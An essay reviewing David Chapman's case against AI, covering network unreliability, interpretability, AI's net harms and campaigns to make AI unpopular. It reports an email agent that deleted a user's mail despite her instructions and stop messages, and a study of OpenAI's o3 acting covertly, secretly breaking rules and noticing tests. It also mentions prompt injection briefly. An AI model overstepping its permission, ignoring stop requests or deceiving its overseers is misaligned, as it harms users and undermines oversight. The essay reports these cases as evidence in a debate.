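The commenter Anonymous Function complained under chavenet's post that Chapman ascribes "deceptive cunning" to mathematics. An image-recognition network's results can mislead the people who use it, even though the network certainly has no wish to deceive anyone. Chapman's notes link to good examples, including a network that classified a sofa with a leopard-print cover as a big cat. Because the network had scored well on photographs of animals, people assumed it recognized their shapes, but it relied heavily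 on the texture of their fur. Chapman concludes that such networks get their power from checking for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns at once.

The research he links to also suggests that this fault can largely be fixed. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape 96% of the time. A standard network chose it 22% of the time. After training on images with scrambled textures, the same kind of network chose the shape 81% of the time and coped better with distorted images. In 2023 a much larger Google network reached 87%. A network could still rely on some other misleading pattern, but "unfixably" is too strong for the fault that Chapman explains best.

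The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls relying on answers that nobody can explain "intellectual debt". Doctors used aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. This was fairly safe because patients' bodies change slowly, so what helped last year's patients would probably help this year's. Relying on a neural network to read job applications is riskier, because applicants change what they write once they learn what gets them hired.

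Avoiding machine learning also does harm if people do the job worse. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* that flawed algorithms still beat managers who trust their intuition in job interviews, and can reduce parole boards' mistakes. Chapman can accept this and still avoid opaque software. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that a commercial tool predicted whether defendants would reoffend with about 65% accuracy. A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions did just as well, and a defendant can read and dispute that formula.

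### Understanding networks and replacing them

No short formula can do what a chatbot does, so Chapman wants research for harder tasks. He argues that AI isn't yet engineering because it has no scientific understanding to build on, and that most AI science studies the wrong thing. Researchers typically change how they train a network and see whether its score improves. Chapman wants to know what a trained network does, step by step, while it performs a particular task.

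His notes include a small success in understanding a network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 plus 3 makes 2, and then worked out its method. Without being programmed with any trigonometry, the network had learned to turn each number into an angle around a circle and combine the angles with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then scored every possible answer by how closely that answer's angle matched the total. It did this on several circles at different speeds, so that only the right answer matched on all of them.

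Engineers can sometimes use such knowledge to build a replacement. In *Curve Circuits*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied the part of an image network that detects curves, then made their own version by setting every number by hand. This is close to what Chapman wants, but on a tiny scale. Today's language models are vastly larger, and nobody has come close to rebuilding one this way.

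Chapman thinks quite different methods could plausibly fix the current defects of text generators. Several papers in his notes describe retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant passages in a database while it writes. In *Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens*, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) matched GPT-3's performance on a standard collection of text with a network one twenty-fifth the size. Editors can correct a passage in a database far more easily than a fact spread across a network's numbers. But a neural network still writes the sentences, and it can misread what it retrieves.

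Understanding AI better may also make it more powerful. Nate Soares, who fears extinction from AI, supports such research, but in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* he predicts that it will reveal "an incredible mess" inside current systems. He also predicts that whatever helps people untangle the mess will make the systems more capable. Chapman sees the difficulty too. He suggests that better text generators are possible, then asks whether they would be good or bad. The question matters because a cheaper and more reliable generator would also be a better tool for propaganda.

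Anonymous Function's jibe that Chapman is angry because neural networks beat the methods of his youth has a serious argument behind it. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which Chapman's notes link to, machine learning pioneer Rich Sutton argued that researchers have repeatedly built human understanding into AI systems, only for general methods that use more computation to outperform them. The essay's prediction has held up very well since 2023 and is a good reason to doubt that systems built from well-understood parts will win in the market. But winning doesn't make a system safe. Chapman's complaint is about reliability, and the most capable method available can still be too unreliable for some uses. If systems built from well-understood parts do lose in the market, companies won't adopt his alternatives voluntarily, and regulation becomes the most important part of his proposal.

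### Is the unreliability unfixable?

Language models have become much more reliable since Chapman wrote. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says coding agents "basically didn't work before December" 2025 and have basically worked since. By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Software suits AI models because their work can be checked. As a larger example, Willison quotes the software entrepreneur Paul Dix on a project in which AI translated a program into another programming language, producing a million lines of code and refining them over a couple of months. The result now runs on millions of developers' machines. The AI could compare its version with the original program, and Dix argues that people can get similar results wherever they can build a system for checking the work. The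 model was still unreliable in Chapman's sense, but the checks caught enough of its mistakes to make the program reliable.

Many tasks have no such check, or nobody applies it in time. Willison's blog also includes an account by the AI researcher Summer Yue, who in February 2026 asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction to wait. It began deleting emails and kept going despite her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

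Training can reduce related faults. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) measured how often OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly, for example by withholding relevant information or secretly breaking a rule. They then trained it to reason about written rules against deception before acting, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also included more remarks that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer, so the model's behaviour in real use is harder to predict.

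An improvement of that size is hard to reconcile with "unfixably unreliable" if Chapman means that training can't make a model much better. He is still right if he means that nobody can guarantee what a model will do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view of one weakness in December 2025. Language models can't firmly separate their users' instructions from instructions in the documents they read, and the agency warned that engineers may never fully fix this. It advised them to limit the damage a model can do when it mixes them up.

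Ordinary software can impose those limits. If Yue's agent had only had permission to read her email, it couldn't have deleted any, no matter what it forgot. Intrinsic cybersecurity is therefore useful for controlling AI systems that people choose to run, as well as for keeping intruders out. Chapman's case for avoiding machine learning is strongest for uses such as medical advice and political posts, where security helps much less because the harm comes from text the model is allowed to produce, and no program can check whether that text is true or wise.

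## Would a bad public image slow AI down?

Chapman's last two actions target AI in general, not just careless uses of it. In the sixth, he asks people to recognize that AI probably does more harm than good, and to shut it down. The seventh is meant to bring this about by making AI so unpopular that the companies paying for it lose interest.

### Does AI do more harm than good?

According to the summary in Fluidity Audiobooks' *AI Is Net Harmful, and, A Negative Public Image For AI* (2024), Chapman thinks AI's harms outweigh its benefits even without counting its longer-term risks. This is hard to calculate, partly because the benefits and harms often go to different people. One common method is to ask users how much they would have to be paid to give up a product. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI, and reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Americans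 wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. With about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year.

But people may want a product only because everyone else has it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American university students about TikTok. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave it for four weeks if their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. So TikTok was making the average user in the study worse off, even though that user wouldn't have quit alone. This is good evidence for Chapman's claim about recommender systems, his main target. It probably doesn't apply to chatbots, which people mostly use by themselves.

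In *The growing AI backlash*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reaches a verdict close to Chapman's, calling generative AI a net negative for society outside coding and "a handful of other domains". He lists damage to schools and universities, mass surveillance, fraud and fake pornography, among other harms. A long list doesn't show that the harms outweigh the benefits either. His exceptions are also a problem for anyone who wants to shut AI down, because the model that writes a programmer's code can also write a swindler's emails, and switching it off would stop both.

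### What would change Chapman's mind?

Chapman says in his introduction that people have described a few dozen reasonably plausible scenarios in which AI leads to disaster, and none in which it leads to good outcomes. He would drop his opposition if someone found a specific beneficial path with a minimal chance of catastrophe. He thinks we should shut AI down until then.

One commenter in an early online discussion of the book flatly rejected the claim that there are no good scenarios. The commenter mainly hoped that AI systems might naturally form the same concepts as people, which would make it much easier to get them to do what people want. That is a reason for optimism, but it isn't yet a path in Chapman's sense, because it provides no next step.

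Chapman also doubts the promised benefits of AI. He writes on his website that promises of an AI utopia "lack any specific substance", and that we can probably get the hypothetical benefits without the risks. Brigitte Gemme, in her review of Chapman, understood him to say that the hope of AI speeding up science enough to eradicate disease is a mirage.

In mathematics, this doubt is out of date. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem in geometry. OpenAI then produced ten results on long-standing open problems. Finding the solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000 in computation, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. Mathematicians probably would not have got all these results as soon without AI, since some of them had spent decades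 trying.

Medicine moves more slowly because a new drug needs trials in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a fatal scarring of the lungs, and then to design a drug to act on it, rentosertib. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is promising, but AI couldn't shorten the twelve weeks of treatment, and the drug still needed much larger trials.

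Some of the benefits come from narrow systems, as Chapman would like. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts only the shapes of proteins. The mathematical results, however, came from general models of the kind he wants to shut down.

None of this meets the other half of Chapman's condition, which concerns catastrophe. Suppose AI brings benefits worth 1 unit a year, along with a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that would do 5,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 units a year, so AI would still be net harmful if its benefits doubled or tripled. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. Better science may add to the danger. According to Schneier, in July 2026 Anthropic published two results its AI had derived in cryptanalysis (code-breaking).

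Chapman's recent writing is more open to good outcomes, a change from finding no good scenarios at all. Reletter's *Meaningness*, a directory page for his newsletter, lists a post from late October 2026 called "Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe". A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts doom. Chapman begins the post by saying that superintelligent AI may well cause doom, or may bring about a eucatastrophe that solves all our problems. In another October post he writes that AI may soon let most people "escape to better places", or force them into worse ones. But the possibility of a good outcome doesn't show how to reach it, and in March 2026 his website still called AI "harmful and risky".

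### Who pays for AI?

Chapman's plan to give AI a bad public image depends on a claim about who funds AI research and why. According to Fluidity Audiobooks' summary, most of the funding comes from the advertising industry, whose main motive "may be to create a positive corporate image" that offsets the obvious harm the industry does.

The claim about who pays was reasonable in 2023. Advertising brought in $238 billion of the $307 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned that year, and nearly all of Meta's $135 billion. The two companies spent $84 billion on research and development, though only some of it went to AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* puts private investment in generative AI companies that year at about $25 billion.

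Advertising still pays for a great deal of AI, but many other sources now fund it too. In early 2026, Alphabet planned to spend $175–185 billion that year on data centres and other long-lived assets, and Meta planned to spend $115–135 billion. Amazon, which earns most of its money from shopping and cloud computing, planned to spend about $200 billion. In February, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment and Anthropic announced $30 billion. Customers contributed less than investors, with OpenAI's sales at about $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic's running at $14 billion a year by February 2026.

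The claim about motive looks much weaker. Alphabet's whole sales and marketing budget in 2023 was $28 billion, and its planned spending for 2026 seems too large to be mainly for publicity. Advertising companies also have a commercial use for AI in their recommender systems. But Chapman says only that image "may" be the main motive, and it could have mattered more in decisions to publish basic research, which brings in no money directly.

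Investors have a different motive. The writer Cory Doctorow says AI companies promise them a share of the wages that employers will save by firing people (quoted in Willison, 2025). An investor who believes this won't be put off by workers' fear of AI, and may even take that fear as a sign that AI works. Advertising has also become a way for AI companies to make money. In *OpenAI looks to online advertising deal*, Mills (2025) connects OpenAI's interest in advertising to the enormous cost of building better models.

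A company that needs outside money has to care what people think of it. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* describes public opinion and commercial confidence as key to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. It suggests that OpenAI's decision to shelve its plans for erotic content in ChatGPT may help it avoid more bad press. So bad publicity might still reduce funding by frightening investors.

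### What happened when AI became unpopular?

In the United States, AI had much of the bad image that Chapman wanted for it by 2026, though there is no sign that his book was responsible. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned.

In a poll NBC News published in March 2026, 26% of registered voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. Only the Democratic Party and Iran ranked lower among the public figures and topics on the list, according to The Blaze's *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason*. That spring, students booed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, when he praised AI in a graduation speech. Krugman's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* mentions several similar incidents and a Pew survey in which adults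 expected AI to be bad for society by a wide margin and bad for themselves by a smaller one.

After Pew's 2025 survey, Alphabet announced plans to spend about twice as much in 2026 as the $91 billion it had spent in 2025, and Meta announced plans to spend well above its 2025 total of $72 billion. If advertising companies were paying for AI mainly to improve their image, they should have been cutting back by then. They might have spent even more on a popular technology, but the prediction that bad publicity would "eliminate their incentive" has failed so far.

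People also kept using AI. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 900 million a year later. The technologist Anil Dash agrees with nearly all the common criticisms of AI, but in September 2025 he complained that competing to express them in the most scathing way had "done zero to slow down adoption" (quoted in Willison 2025). He blamed the continued adoption partly on companies that build AI into products people already have, but he also pointed out that people were choosing to download the apps.

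AI companies have noticed their bad public image. Digiday reports that marketers are finding more work calming the public conversation about AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that this will help. In remarks from August that Willison (2026) quotes, he calls the problem "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, and says most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive.

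In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety made a more direct attempt to use bad publicity against an AI company. It organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" as Anthropic prepared to sell shares (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). By early December it was too soon to tell whether investors would care.

### Data centres and local politics

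Public opposition has had its clearest effect on the construction of data centres. AI companies need huge ones, which require land, electricity and usually permission from a local government. In September 2025, the news site Heatmap found that 44% of American voters were in favour of having a data centre nearby and 42% were against it. According to SmarterX, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz cited polling in 2026 in which a vast majority of Americans opposed building them.

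Google gave up a planned data centre in Indianapolis in September 2025, just before the city's council was due to vote on it. Microsoft dropped one in Caledonia, Wisconsin, soon afterwards because of local opposition. Heatmap counted at least 25 such cancellations in the United States in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. Together these projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. OpenAI and its partners were planning 10 gigawatts for their Stargate project alone, so the cancellations are a real loss of capacity but have hardly stopped the industry from expanding.

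Google is an advertising company, and it did back down under public hostility. But it was about to face a vote it could lose, which is a much more immediate problem than a worse reputation. The residents also complained mostly about water, noise and electricity bills, so a cleaner and quieter data centre might have satisfied many of them while running the same AI.

A bad national image may still help local opponents by making politicians bolder. In *AI's Public Relations Emergency*, Kantrowitz notes that American leaders investigated Amazon, Facebook and Google in the last decade even though those companies were more popular than the politicians. AI now polls below all the major candidates, so a politician risks less by acting against it. This seems a more promising version of Chapman's idea, because a law applies to companies whether or not they care about their image.

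### Would companies race anyway?

Another commenter in the early discussion of Chapman's book thought that disapproval would fail because racing to build AI is rational for each participant, even if it is bad for all of them. Someone asked in reply how it could be rational to race towards something that is very likely to kill you.

The answer depends on how much difference one company makes. Suppose ten companies are racing to build the technology, with a combined 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one dropping out would lower that chance to 19%. The company that drops out gives up all its profits and still faces nearly the whole danger. The students who wouldn't quit TikTok on their own were in a similar position. If only one company could build the technology, stopping would remove the danger, and carrying on would be much harder to defend.

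Publicity aimed at one company does little about this, since its rivals can take over its customers. A rule that binds every company works better, but only within its jurisdiction. After Tucson's council unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, the developer kept pursuing the project outside the city. Countries can compete in the same way. One commenter suggested treaties like those on nuclear weapons, but doubted that anyone could monitor AI development well enough to enforce them.

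The psychologist Geoffrey Miller offered a possible way around this in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that if people came to see building advanced AI as shameful, the industry would lose researchers, investors and business partners, and that this stigma could act faster than formal regulation. Unlike Chapman's proposal, this doesn't depend on advertising companies or their motives. So far the industry has had little trouble attracting money or people. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers as much as $300 million over four years, but it was trying to outbid other AI companies, not to overcome moral objections. People who say in a poll that they dislike AI also wouldn't necessarily refuse to work with someone who builds it.

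One of the gloomier commenters predicted that it would take a huge disaster caused by AI to get a worldwide ban, because the average person was too ignorant to see the risk and the public would do nothing before then. That was too pessimistic about public opinion, which turned against AI without a disaster on that scale, but there is still no sign of a ban.

### What could bad publicity damage?

The strongest objections come from people who think a campaign against AI might work. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a large study in which a British group tested messages meant to raise alarm about AI. Warnings of human extinction largely failed, but warnings about AI in warfare and environmental damage did better. The article predicts a flood of such messages, some from companies that want regulations to hold back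 their competitors.

Testing messages isn't dishonest in itself, since a message can be both popular and true. But campaigners who keep whichever messages provoke people most would be doing what Chapman condemns recommender systems for in the fifth action. They could avoid this by first deciding which harms are worst and then testing only how to explain them.

Mistakes also spread easily when they suit a campaign. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao overstated by a factor of about a thousand how much water a proposed data centre in Chile would use compared with the local population. The figures she was given used the wrong unit, and she corrected the error after a blogger pointed it out. A town that relied on the original number might reject a harmless project, or worry about water when it should worry about electricity.

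A programmer who wants AI to slow down writes in *Conflicted on AI politics*, a post on the same forum as Miller's, that they are reluctant to join people who reflexively stress the negative side of change, because that habit has done great harm in housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Germany's retreat from nuclear power shows that a bad image can stop a technology and that stopping it can do harm. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the country replaced its lost nuclear power mainly with coal, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. China kept building reactors during the same period.

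*Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (Schneier, 2025) recommends more selective criticism. It says scientists should document harmful uses of AI, but also draw attention to ethical developers and use AI themselves to help the communities they serve. Selective criticism gives a company a reason to improve, since it can earn a better reputation than its rivals. If people condemn everything called AI, a company can't improve its reputation by being careful. Chapman might accept that, because he wants the companies to stop, not to improve. But the backlash hasn't stopped them, whereas the wish to avoid bad press may have helped keep erotic content out of ChatGPT.
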